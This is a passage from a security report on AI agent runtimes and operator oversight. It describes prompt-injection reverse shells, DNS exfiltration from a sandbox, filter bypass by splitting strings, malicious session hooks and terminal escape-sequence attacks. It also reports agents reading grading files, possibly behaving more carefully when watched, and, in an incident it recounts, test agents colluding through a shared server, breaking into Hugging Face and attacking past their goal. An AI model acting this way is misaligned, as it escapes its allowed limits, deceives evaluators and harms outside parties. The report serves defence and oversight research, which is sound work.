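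Attackers use the same files on purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware that compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, in May 2026. It added a hook to Claude Code's project settings that ran at the start of a session, and a task to the settings of the code editor VS Code that ran when someone opened the folder. Both collected credentials again and looked for other projects to infect. The malware spread as ordinary code and did not rely on a model following malicious instructions.

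### Deleting, rebuilding and blocking

Someone who knows about the forgotten UTC line can delete it, but sessions that have already loaded it may still have it in their context, and any code they wrote because of it stays wrong. The operator would have to check the agents' work and either end those sessions or tell the agents about the change.

Leaked passwords are harder to delete because copies may remain in transcripts and snapshots, so the company should also replace the passwords. Instructions can be copied in the same way. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes an agent that took an instruction from an external note and kept it in memory after the note was gone.

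Deleting the package infected with Mini Shai-Hulud would leave its hook in place, and the hook would run again at the start of the next session. Clearing the conversation wouldn't remove the hook either. Someone has to inspect and rebuild the startup settings, hooks, editor tasks and plugins in the first project and in others.

A clean rebuild can remove changes nobody has found, as long as it starts from clean material. E2B's templates build a sandbox from written instructions, whereas a snapshot copies whatever was there when someone took it. If malware was running at the time, every sandbox started from the snapshot would run it too. On AgentCore, a new runtime version resets session storage but leaves EFS and S3 Files untouched. Running sessions also keep the old code until they end, so the company would have to stop them. Downloading the project again brings back any malicious hook committed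 to its Git repository.

Rebuilding also discards deliberate repairs. If an operator fixes a time-zone setting only inside the microVM, the next one will have the same fault, so the fix belongs in the container image or the repository. A rebuild also can't take back credentials that an attacker has already copied.

Some data remains outside the workspace. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests of seven families of openly available models in which the model server kept cached results from steps that the harness had discarded. In 25 of 63 cases, the cached results changed a decision they shouldn't have affected. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a conversation's cached state between turns. An operator couldn't see it from a shell in the agent's container.

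Much of this cleanup would be unnecessary if agents couldn't change their own configuration files. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking all such changes, including those to hooks, tool settings and instruction files. The user shouldn't be able to approve exceptions and should make any changes by hand.

This rule still lets an operator deliberately repair the file by editing it from a second shell. But the system has to distinguish the operator's processes from the agent's, and file permissions in AgentCore's session storage can't do that. The company would need to run the agent's commands in an operating-system sandbox.

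The rule is less effective against accidents. It would stop the agent from saving passwords in `CLAUDE.md`, but not in an ordinary notes file, and it wouldn't have stopped the operator from adding the UTC line himself. It also has a drawback, because the agents that *Bad Memory* studies are explicitly instructed to maintain such files. NVIDIA separately recommends limiting how long sandboxes last so that secrets and old code don't build up in them.

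Whether the rule stops malware depends on who runs the infected code. If the agent installed a package carrying Mini Shai-Hulud inside a suitable sandbox, the malware's attempt to add the hook would fail, because the sandbox covers every process the agent starts. If Jonas installed the same package from his second shell, its code would run outside the agent's sandbox and could write the hook, just as Jonas could by hand.

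A company can catch some of these changes by checking files as the harness loads them. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording a hash of each rule file, which the company could compare with the hash of the approved version. The check would have flagged the UTC line three days later, when the next session loaded it. It would also flag a deliberate repair until someone approved the new version.

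## Attacks through the terminal, in both directions

Jonas had the company's permission to open his shell, but an attacker can run commands in an agent's runtime without it. A runtime that an attacker controls can also harm the operator who logs in to inspect it.

One of the five main routes in for attackers is prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a spreadsheet, and the model follows them.

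| Route | What the attacker starts with | Why it works | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed terminal service | Network access to the service | The service opens a shell without checking who is asking | A login check on every connection |
| Web page reaching a local service | A page that the user visits | The user's own browser makes the connection | A secret that the page can't read |
| Stolen token or connection link | A copy of a valid credential | The service can't tell the thief from the owner | Short lifetimes and quick revocation |
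| Session ID not tied to its user | A valid login and someone else's session ID | The service checks the login but not whose session it is | A record of who owns each session |
| Prompt injection | Text that the agent will read | The agent runs the attacker's commands itself | A narrow role and limits on outgoing traffic |

### A shell for anyone who connected

marimo is an open-source notebook for writing and running Python. It isn't an agent platform, but its editor has a terminal that works much like AgentCore's. Until version 0.23.0, anyone who could reach the terminal's address got a shell.

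OSV's *PYSEC-2026-407* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that before opening a shell, the terminal's code checked only that the notebook was in editing mode and that the machine supported terminals. It didn't check the login, although the code for marimo's main connection did. A general login component ran before both, but it only labelled a failed login as unauthenticated and left each part of the program to refuse the connection. Turning on authentication therefore didn't protect the terminal. In the default Docker set-up, the shell ran as root.

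The cloud security company Sysdig set up honeypots, deliberately vulnerable machines that record what attackers do. Its *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) reports that the first attack using the flaw came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory, before anyone had published a working exploit. The attacker ran a short test, left, came back to look around by hand, and then opened the `.env` file and read the fake AWS keys Sysdig had put there.

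Sysdig describes this as credential theft in under three minutes, but that counts only the session in which the attacker read the file. The theft came about 13 minutes after the first connection. The figure of 9 hours and 41 minutes comes from Sysdig's own machines, so someone could have attacked a real server earlier. Sysdig infers that attackers are using AI to write exploits this quickly, but the evidence is weak. The advisory named the address and the missing check, so an attacker had little left to work out.

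The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited on 23 April 2026 and set a deadline of 7 May for dealing with it, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2026-39987*, 2026).

Sources differ on the last vulnerable version of marimo. The advisory's text gives 0.20.4, and Sysdig repeats it, but marimo's *Security Release CWE 306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* and the list of versions at the end of OSV's entry give 0.22.5. A team running 0.22 that read only the advisory's text would have wrongly thought it was safe.

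Upgrading keeps strangers out of the terminal but doesn't invalidate any keys they have already copied, so Sysdig recommends replacing every credential on a machine that was open to the internet. It also recommends putting a firewall or a separate login in front of the notebook, which would help if the developers forgot another check.

### Web pages that reach the user's own machine

A firewall can't protect a service from a browser on the same machine. Developers often let a local service listen only on localhost, an address that programs on one computer use to talk to each other, so nobody outside can connect to it directly. But when a user opens a web page, the page's code runs in the user's browser, which can connect to localhost.

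OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, automatically started a local server that had no login. OSV's *GHSA-vxw4-wv6m-9hhh* (2026) reports that the server would run shell commands, create interactive terminals and return the contents of any file, all with the user's permissions. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading another server's replies, but OpenCode's server allowed every site to read its replies. A malicious advertisement could therefore have run commands on the machine of anyone who had OpenCode open.

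The person who reported the flaw confirmed the attack in Firefox and noted that recent versions of Chrome may ask the user for permission first. The developers had not replied to an email sent in November 2025. NVD's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) lists 1.0.216 as the fixed version. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) lists the exploitation status as "poc", meaning a demonstration existed. That entry dates from 13 January 2026, the day after publication, so it's weak evidence about what attackers did later.

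The advisory also warns that any program on the machine could use the server, and gives a malicious npm package as an example. Such a package would usually gain little, because it already runs with the user's permissions. The risk is greater from a program that has fewer permissions than the user but can still reach localhost. If an agent's commands ran in a sandbox that allowed access to localhost, they could have used OpenCode's server to run something outside the sandbox.

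OpenCode's *Server* now describes a server that listens on localhost by default and accepts extra websites only if the user names them. The server can still run shell commands, and it requires a password only if the user sets one. Without a password, programs on the same machine may still be able to call it.

Anthropic's Claude Code extensions for code editors had a related flaw in 2025. They ran a WebSocket service on localhost to pass information between the editor and the agent, and the service accepted connections from any web page. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that the browser rule that separates websites doesn't apply to WebSockets, so the service had to check connections itself. A page could find the service's port, which changed each time, by trying them all.

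The attacker gained less here than with OpenCode. According to OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), a web page could read any file through the VS Code extension, but it could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. Through the JetBrains version, it could get only selected text, syntax errors and the names of open files. Datadog built a demonstration that read a file. Anthropic released a fix on 13 June 2025, in version 1.0.24 for VS Code and 0.1.9 for JetBrains.

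The fixed extension requires a token, which it keeps in a file on the machine. Claude Code can read the file but a web page can't, so the page can no longer connect to the extension. A malicious program running under the user's account could presumably read the token too.

### Copied passwords and other people's sessions

A login check doesn't stop someone who has a working password. Railway, a cloud-hosting company, lets a user run OpenCode on a remote machine and connect to it from a laptop. At the end of the set-up, Railway prints a connection command containing the server's address and generated password. Railway tells users to keep the password private, but people paste commands into chats and support tickets, and shells save them in a history file. Anyone who finds the command there can use it to connect.

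AgentCore accepts shell connections only over encrypted WebSockets, which stops an eavesdropper from reading a token in transit but not someone who takes it from a user's laptop. AWS recommends that customers who use bearer tokens check the issuer, signature, expiry, intended audience and scopes. A stolen token is genuine, so it passes all these checks until it expires. A short lifetime limits how long the thief can open new connections, but a shell that is already open can stay open after the token expires.

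AgentCore relies on the customer's software to track which user each session belongs to, so an attacker may not need to steal a credential.

Suppose the billing company puts its agent behind a website for support staff. Lena's browser sends her message and a session ID to the website, which calls AgentCore under the website's own role. Lena replaces her session ID with that of a colleague, Omar. AgentCore still accepts the call, because the website is allowed to use the runtime, and passes her message to Omar's microVM. The agent there may answer from Omar's conversation and files. If the website also offers a terminal, the same change gives Lena a shell in Omar's microVM.

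The website can prevent this by storing the owner of every session and checking that the logged-in user is that owner. Looking up Lena's session from her login, and never accepting an ID from the browser, would be safer still. Long, random IDs are harder to guess but can leak, since they appear in reconnect commands and in CloudTrail's records.

The website's check doesn't apply to an operator who calls AgentCore directly. AWS allows such a call only if the caller may use both the runtime and its endpoint, but it doesn't check who owns the session. A company that wants to keep Jonas out of the payroll department's sessions could give payroll a separate runtime.

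The website could make a similar mistake with the user's name. When an agent needs access to someone's Slack or GitHub account, the calling software can specify the user by putting an identifier in its request to AgentCore. AgentCore treats the identifier as plain text and doesn't verify it with a login service. If the website copied it from Lena's browser, she could enter Omar's and have the agent use his accounts. AWS recommends signed login tokens instead and advises customers who don't need the plain identifier to block it. A signed token would prove that the request came from Lena, but the website would still have to check that the session was hers.

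### Prompt injection as a route to a shell

In the attacks described so far, someone connects to the runtime from outside. An attacker can also use prompt injection to make the agent open the connection from inside. BeyondTrust demonstrated this on AgentCore's Code Interpreter.

The demonstration in BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) begins with a spreadsheet file that contains instructions as well as data:

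1. A user gives the file to a chatbot and asks for an analysis, and the chatbot includes its text in the model's context.
2. The model takes the hidden instructions for part of the request and writes Python code that carries them out.
3. The Code Interpreter runs the code, which contacts the attacker's server and waits for commands.
4. The attacker types a command, the code runs it, and the output goes back to the attacker.

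Security researchers call this a reverse shell, because the machine under attack makes the connection. The attacker gets an interactive shell without logging in to AWS or needing permission to open a terminal, so restricting that permission would not protect a company against this attack.

BeyondTrust doesn't report how often models follow such instructions, so the demonstration shows only what happens once the injection works. BeyondTrust recommends newer models and guardrails, which make success less likely but can't rule it out. An attacker could also run hostile code without fooling the model. The Code Interpreter includes more than 270 third-party packages, and a compromised one could open the same channel as soon as the agent's code loaded it.

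On AgentCore Runtime, prompt injection could also lead to a shell through the platform server, which runs in each microVM and manages the session and its storage. Like OpenCode's server, it listens on localhost. An agent with no tool for running commands may still have one that fetches web addresses. If a malicious page caused the agent to fetch a localhost address, the request could reach the platform server.

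AWS says the damage would be limited to the current session because the platform server has no access to other customers' work or other sessions. Within the session, unauthorised access could provide a shell or disrupt the virtual machine. The execution role's credentials are in the same microVM, so the harm could extend to anything the role can access.

AWS advises customers to block localhost addresses in the agent's network tools, and to allow only specific ports if the agent needs a helper program on the same machine. This filter works for an agent that can only fetch pages. If the agent can also run code, that code can open its own connection and bypass the filter. Such an agent can already run commands, so its access to the platform server would mainly matter if the server's shell had wider permissions than the agent's own account.

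### How data left the Code Interpreter's sandbox

The Code Interpreter has three network modes. Public mode allows internet access, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. BeyondTrust's reverse shell worked in the third, sandbox mode, which AWS originally described as "complete isolation with no external access".

It used DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A program that needs an address sends a query to a nearby server, which forwards it until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run that last server. If code in the sandbox looks up a name in that domain with a stolen password in it, the attacker receives the password in the query and can put a command in the answer. The sandbox never connects directly to the attacker's machine.

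BeyondTrust's version delivered commands three characters at a time and returned output in pieces of up to 60 characters. A 3,000-byte invoice would become 4,000 characters when encoded and take 67 lookups to send. The researchers used the channel to list the files in a test account's cloud storage and read invented customer records and keys, using the permissions of the interpreter's role.

Unit 42 found the same gap separately. Its researchers noticed that the sandbox could send logs to Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, so it had to be able to look up at least some addresses. They tried an unrelated domain, and the lookup worked. They then put a short piece of text into a lookup and saw it arrive on a server they controlled. Unit 42 adds that customers who trusted the word "sandbox" often gave these interpreters powerful roles they would never have given one with internet access.

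AWS's response changed several times. BeyondTrust says it reported the problem on 1 September 2025 and AWS deployed a fix on 1 November. On 17 November, the day Unit 42 submitted its own report, AWS told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix. In December AWS decided to change the documentation instead. It said the service was operating as expected, because sandbox mode needs DNS to reach S3, and recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026 and later updated its article to say that AWS had closed the DNS channel on 15 April. Parts of the article that predate the update still say AWS won't fix the problem.

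VPC mode, the recommended alternative, isn't safe by default. Gębala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reported that on 26 April data could still leave through DNS in this mode unless the customer had also set up Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that blocks lookups of unapproved domains. This was one person's test, but it fits with AWS's advice to Unit 42 to use the same firewall to stop DNS leaks in VPC mode.

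A company that relied on AWS's automated check could miss this. The *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* rule marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it runs in public or sandbox mode. An interpreter in VPC mode without the firewall passes, even though it leaks according to Gębala's test. Sandbox mode still fails the check, although AWS has since closed its DNS channel.

Even with DNS closed, data can leave by other routes. AWS's sample network policies allow access only to named S3 buckets. Without a limit like that, an attacker might copy files to their own bucket. No network rule would stop an agent from printing credentials in the chat, as one did for NVIDIA's testers.

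Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes a problem that the DNS fix doesn't address. Code in the sandbox could reach S3 but not most other AWS services. To use S3, it needed the role's credentials, which the metadata service supplied. AWS rejected submitted code that contained the metadata service's address or part of its path, but the filter matched only those exact strings, so the researchers got past it by splitting them into pieces. They received the credentials as ordinary output and used them from outside the sandbox to access services that the interpreter couldn't reach.

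AWS replied that this was expected behaviour, but it published its guide to credentials in response. AWS states in the guide that the metadata service supplies credentials regardless of the network mode.

Sonrai's test started with a caller who was allowed to run code, but its design advice also helps against prompt injection. If an agent always needs the same few operations, such as looking up one invoice, developers can write them as fixed functions outside the sandbox and let the agent call only those. The interpreter then needs hardly any permissions of its own. An attacker could still misuse the functions, for instance by looking up invoices one after another.

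AWS has made credentials harder to steal when a flaw in an agent's application lets outsiders choose which address it fetches. Unit 42 found that the metadata service would answer a simple web request, so an attacker could exploit such a flaw without running code. The newer version of the service first requires a token, and getting one takes a different kind of request that these flaws usually can't produce. Since 14 February 2026, newly deployed agents accept only the newer version, and owners of older agents can switch the old one off. The Code Interpreter still allowed both versions by default when Unit 42 published its findings, but this makes little difference because anyone who can run code there can also request the token.

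### Hostile output on the operator's screen

An operator who suspects any of these attacks will probably open a shell to investigate, and the attacker may have left a file there that is dangerous even to print.

Terminals treat some sequences of characters as instructions rather than text to display. These control sequences can change the colour, move the cursor, set the window's title or, in some terminals, copy text to the clipboard. AgentCore's shells pass them through unchanged. If the agent has downloaded a file containing control sequences and the operator prints it in the shell, the terminal on the operator's laptop follows them.

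The simplest use of escape sequences is to hide text. A script could contain a line that uploads a password, followed by a sequence that moves the cursor back and covers the line with something harmless. The operator would then approve the script without seeing the upload line.

Some escape sequences also make the terminal reply, and the reply travels the same way as keystrokes. The old Unix terminal xterm had such a flaw (CVE-2003-0063). A hostile file could set the window's title to a command and then make the terminal report the title, which put the command on the user's command line. Title reporting led to another vulnerability two decades later in iTerm2, a terminal for Macs, which was fixed in version 3.5.2 (CVE-2024-38396).

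With a flaw like xterm's, the planted command goes to whatever the terminal is connected to. If Jonas prints the file in a remote shell, the command reaches the shell in the microVM. An attacker who already controls the agent might gain little from that, unless Jonas's shell runs under a more powerful account. If Jonas saves the output and prints it later on his laptop, the command reaches the laptop's shell. Terminal recordings carry the same risk because they store the raw output.

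Updating the terminal fixes known flaws, and many terminals let users turn off title reports and clipboard access. It's also safer to open an unfamiliar file in a viewer that shows control characters as visible symbols. A company could strip escape sequences from the whole connection, but then text editors and the agent's own interface would stop working properly.

None of this helps if the reader is another agent, because whatever it reads in the runtime goes into its context. Ordinary text in a log file could act as a prompt injection against a coding agent on Jonas's laptop, where his own files and credentials are. He would have to sandbox that agent as well.

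### Credentials that travel with the operator

Operators sometimes make their own credentials usable from the machine they are inspecting. SSH does this through agent forwarding, where the "agent" is a small program on the user's laptop that holds their keys. If Jonas turns forwarding on, programs on the remote machine can use this agent to log in to other servers as him. The key never leaves the laptop, but anyone with sufficient access to the remote machine can do the same while he is connected.

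In 2019, an attacker broke into Matrix.org, which runs servers for the Matrix chat system. The attacker got in through a vulnerable build server, a machine that compiles and tests software, and then reached the production servers using SSH keys that administrators had forwarded.

This danger arises on machines that people enter by SSH, which AgentCore's shells don't use. Copying a credential to the runtime is riskier than forwarding one, because the copy stays after the operator leaves. When a user sets up a remote OpenCode agent with Railway's command-line tool, the tool copies the user's local sign-ins for model providers to the agent's machine. Railway says it copies only these credentials and leaves local chats where they are. The copying is convenient and documented, but a prompt injection that made the agent read its own settings could expose the user's account with the model provider.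 Putting the machine to sleep doesn't remove the credentials, because Railway keeps the disk.

A user can avoid this by signing in on the remote machine with a separate key that has a low spending limit. The attacker could still steal and use that key, but the user could cancel it without disrupting anything else. For SSH, an operator can leave forwarding off or have the laptop ask for confirmation each time something uses the key. Confirmation works only if the operator notices a request that he didn't cause.

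### Entering a hostile container

Opening a shell in a container has itself triggered attacks. A container shares its kernel with the host, the machine it runs on. To open the shell, a program on the host enters the container's isolated environment and starts the shell there. This briefly exposes the host's program to whatever else is in the container.

In 2019 researchers found a flaw in runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start and enter containers. The flaw, CVE-2019-5736, let hostile code running as root in a container overwrite runc's program file on the host. Because the host normally ran runc as root, the attacker's version then had control of the whole machine. The code could wait to attack until an administrator opened a shell in the container, perhaps because it was behaving strangely.

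The developers fixed the flaw by having runc work from a protected copy of itself when it enters a container, so hostile code can't reach the original. Updating runc fixed this flaw but doesn't protect against undiscovered ones. The attack needed root inside the container, which is a reason to follow AWS's advice to run custom containers under a non-root account. On AgentCore, that advice may not cover one-shot commands, which ran as root in BeyondTrust's test.

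A microVM limits the harm from such a flaw because it has its own kernel. Hostile code that broke out of a container inside an AgentCore microVM would still be in that session's virtual machine and would need another flaw to get out. Ordinary containers on a shared server lack that barrier, so opening a shell to investigate one user's agent could put every other session on the server at risk. An operator could instead copy the suspect container's files to an isolated machine and read them there, but couldn't observe the running processes that way.

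## Stepping in by hand while the agent works

An operator who opens a shell and finds a problem will usually want to do something about it. The agent may stop, change course or carry on regardless, depending on which of these he does:

- Observation is reading the agent's files, processes or transcript without changing anything.
- Interruption is pausing or stopping what the agent is doing.
- Correction is changing what the agent does next, either by instructing it or by changing something that it then takes into account.
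- Takeover is controlling the agent's environment directly, in place of the agent.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and distinguishes interruption from takeover in much the same way.

Opening a shell lets an operator observe the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent, correct it or take over from it. The harness doesn't normally detect the login, so it keeps calling the model and running commands. If the operator opens a shell because the agent is deleting files, the deletions continue while the shell opens. Repairing a file changes the workspace, but it corrects the agent only if the agent reads the file again. The operator hasn't taken over either, because the agent can still write to everything the operator is working on.

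Jonas has to pause the agent separately. In Claude Code's own terminal, he can press Esc. From a second shell with sufficient permissions, he can freeze the harness with `kill -STOP` and its process number, and resume it with `kill -CONT`. This freezes only that process, so an upload the harness has already started may continue. On AgentCore, freezing the program that answers health checks could also cause the service to shut down the whole microVM.

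A pause can also come at a bad moment. Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how a system should undo what the agent has just done. If the agent has uploaded 140 of 300 wrong invoices, stopping at once leaves 140 to repair, while finishing the upload could leave 300. But if the invoices are right and only the next task is wrong, it's better to let the upload finish.

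### How an edit disappears

Suppose the invoice in `/workspace/5120.json` has no postcode and gives the total as €480 instead of €408. A user has asked the agent to add the postcode, and Jonas wants to correct the total.

1. At 10:00 the agent reads the file, so its context now contains a copy with the €480 total.
2. At 10:01 Jonas changes the total to €408 in a second shell and saves the file.
3. At 10:02 the agent adds the postcode to its copy and writes the whole file back.

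The file now has a postcode and a total of €480, and Jonas's correction is gone. Nobody gets an error message because both programs wrote to the file successfully. Database engineers call this a lost update.

The correction might have survived if the agent had used an editing tool that replaces only part of the file. But the agent's context would still contain the old total. If the user then asked for an email to the customer, the agent might write €480, even though the file was right.

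Pausing the agent first doesn't solve this. If Jonas pauses it at 10:01, edits the file and lets it continue, the agent still has its old copy and can overwrite his changes with it. The pause only keeps the agent from writing to the file while Jonas is editing it.

Locking the file has the same weakness, because the agent can write its old copy as soon as Jonas releases the lock. Linux file locks are also usually advisory, so they stop only programs that check for them. Jonas could remove write permission instead, but AgentCore doesn't enforce permissions in its session storage. On other systems, an agent that owns the file could restore the permission or save its version under a new name.

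A harness can protect the file better by comparing the file's current contents with what the agent last read and blocking the write if they differ. The agent then has to read the file again, which also brings its context up to date. This works for the harness's own editing tool, but not if the agent runs a script that overwrites the file.

Jonas could also work on a copy, using Git to create a second working directory with its own branch. When he merges his branch with the agent's, Git combines edits to separate parts of a file and reports a conflict if both branches changed the same lines. This suits code but not the live invoice store, because there is only one. A copy also doesn't help if the agent needs the correction immediately.

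Exo, the platform that records agents' terminals, lets someone fork a Claude Code conversation, which starts a new branch from the parent's transcript. Adaptive warns that both branches use the same files rather than separate copies, so edits can still conflict. Merging the branch adds a summary of it to the original conversation but doesn't merge any Git changes.

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent. Jonas could write, "I changed the total in 5120.json to €408. Read the file again before you edit it." In Claude Code, the agent wouldn't see this message until any running tool calls had finished, so it might write the old version first. He should pause the agent, check that nothing it started is still writing, make the edit, tell the agent and let it continue. He should look at the file afterwards.

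Another approach avoids simultaneous edits by having the agent wait. In *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026), the agent submits a plan, an email draft or a code change to a web page, where a person can edit it before the agent acts. In one demonstration, Claude Code planned the training of an image classifier, the user added instructions to two of the steps, and the agent carried out the revised plan. The paper presents three such walkthroughs but no controlled study. The agent relies on written instructions to know when to submit its work, so it could act without review if it failed to follow them.

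### Who has the keyboard

Exo gives people in a shared session one of three roles. The host starts the session, can always type, and decides who else can. One other person at a time can be the controller, who types alongside the host. Viewers can watch and ask for control. When someone opens a shared link, exo checks that they have access to the agent and then adds them as a viewer.

Making someone the controller doesn't pause the agent. The controller's input normally reaches the agent as a message, so it counts as correction, despite the role's name.

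A session can also end up with nobody able to type. If the host loses the connection, they keep the role, and nobody new can become controller until they return. An existing controller can carry on, but if there isn't one, a viewer who sees the agent about to overwrite the wrong invoices can't tell it to stop. A team that relies on shared sessions should therefore appoint a controller before the work starts, or make sure someone else can cancel the run.

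OpenAI's agent Operator let users take over more completely, by pressing "Take Over" and controlling the agent's computer with mouse and keyboard. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) describes how Operator asked users to record their changes before it resumed. This deals with the problem of the agent's old copy if users remember everything they did. Jonas might report the new total but forget that he also installed a package to calculate it.

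Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who were new to agents use Operator and a similar product, Manus. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides. Users often misunderstood the takeover. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one participant said when Operator asked her to take over and sign in to Google Slides. She thought she had to make the slides herself.

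Other participants asked for a pause or stop button, and some didn't want to message Manus while it was working in case they derailed it. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical error. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Experienced users would probably do better, but they too can take over only when they notice that the agent needs help. The study had no group without a takeover button, so it doesn't show whether the button improved the results.

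### How much takeover helps

*ProSoftArena* (2026) is a set of 436 tasks in professional software, which agents perform on a virtual Windows computer. One experiment measured the effect of human help by having two models work in the code editor VS Code under three conditions: alone, with an expert who watched and could take control at any time, or with an expert whom the agent could ask to perform a step. The basic tasks used a single function of the program, and the longer ones combined several.

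| Model and tasks | Success alone | Success with takeover | Success when the agent could ask | Takeovers per task | Expert's working time per task with takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 1.0 | 16.0 seconds |
| GPT-5, longer | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 1.4 | 20.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, longer | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 3.9 | 62.4 seconds |

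The gains are large, but they come from a small experiment. The percentages would fit 18 basic tasks and 15 longer ones. If so, Qwen improved from one success to ten on the longer tasks.

It's also unclear how much of the work the agents still did. Across the benchmark's 13 programs, people took an average of 14.8 seconds to do a basic task themselves and 83.1 seconds to do a longer one. The experts in the takeover experiment spent more than 14.8 seconds per basic task on their interventions alone, so they might have saved time by doing the whole task themselves, though the VS Code tasks may have been slower than most. The intervention times also exclude the time experts spent only watching the agent.

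Letting the agent ask for help took much less of people's time but achieved little, because the agents rarely asked. Neither model asked for help on the basic tasks, even though GPT-5 failed almost half of them. Newer models may be better at recognizing when they are struggling, but with these two, someone had to watch for mistakes.

### When the operator becomes part of the test

*ProSoftArena*'s scoring scripts check the files and settings at the end of a task, so the agent gets the same mark even if the expert did most of the work. That's acceptable when a study reports the expert's help. An ordinary evaluation is meant to measure the agent alone, but an operator can affect the result without intending to help.

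Suppose a company is testing whether an agent can find the time-zone fault in the invoice code. The run is slow, so an operator opens a shell and runs the hidden tests used for grading. Python's test program pytest normally leaves a folder called `.pytest_cache`, which can list the tests that failed. If the agent looks there and finds `test_late_order_berlin`, it has a strong hint about the fault. This is plausible, because Bühler and colleagues found agents reading grading files even in some runs that passed every test.

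The operator's processes can also affect the agent. A preview server he starts may occupy the network port the agent needs, or slow the machine until the agent's tests time out. The agent may also list the running processes, see his shell and infer that someone is watching. If it then behaves more carefully, the evaluation will overstate how safe it is when unwatched.

An incident in July 2026 provides some indirect evidence. OpenAI agents taking security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents left notes and files on a shared server. Other agents found them, often realised they could use the server to cooperate, and began to share answers and divide up work. One agent searched another test environment, hoping an earlier agent had left a solution there.

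Information about grading also changed what the agents did. Some had read the test's public code and believed the grader checked how they had found an answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer. OpenAI's own grader didn't make that check.

These agents reacted to other agents' notes and to public code, so the incident doesn't show how often an operator's files would have a similar effect. It is still a reason for evaluators to keep their notes and grading scripts off the agent's machine. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by inspecting a copy of the workspace after the run.

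If someone did have access during a run, the test report should give:

- the kind of access, and when the person connected and disconnected
- every command, file change and message, including any that seemed harmless
- whether the agent was running or paused at the time, and what anyone told it
- the number of interventions and the time people spent on them, including time spent watching
- the scores of runs without any intervention, separately from the rest

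*ProSoftArena* reports several of these figures, so readers can question how much the agents contributed. Shome and colleagues' study gives readers less information to judge this. The interviewer questioned participants when a tool got stuck and sometimes stepped in when it seemed broken, but the team didn't code those sessions separately.

### Too many agents to visit

One person can closely watch one agent, or perhaps a few. If a company ran 30,000 agents at once, spending five minutes with each would take 2,500 hours, which is an eight-hour day for more than 300 people. Many of the agents would finish before anyone reached them.

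Spot checks reduce the work but miss rare problems. Suppose ten of the 30,000 agents are misbehaving and operators inspect 300 chosen at random, which takes 25 hours. They have just under a 10% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Feng and colleagues point out that watching doesn't guarantee attention. An operator on the 200th uneventful session may well miss something.

Officials who run such systems disagree about human involvement. At an event in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insisted that a person must always be involved. These positions are closer than they sound if "involved" can mean responding to alerts and having the power to stop the agents. Felipe Fernandez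 of the security company Fortinet Federal asked for a "kill switch", which wouldn't require anyone to watch each session.

### How OpenAI found and stopped its agents

The Hugging Face incident was a severe test of human oversight. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were using the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators. Five minutes with each would have taken 100 hours. OpenAI's technical report describes several occasions on which people did notice something:

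- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a security evaluation called ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator access to the shared server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on 7 July.
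- On 19 July another alert, about unusual requests under the server's cloud roles, started the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity.

By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to the agents on 20 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this happened when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

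Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. A live terminal probably wouldn't have prevented this, because on 27 June the responders already knew which evaluation was involved and that its agents were exchanging messages through the server. They had enough information to interrupt the run but decided against it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

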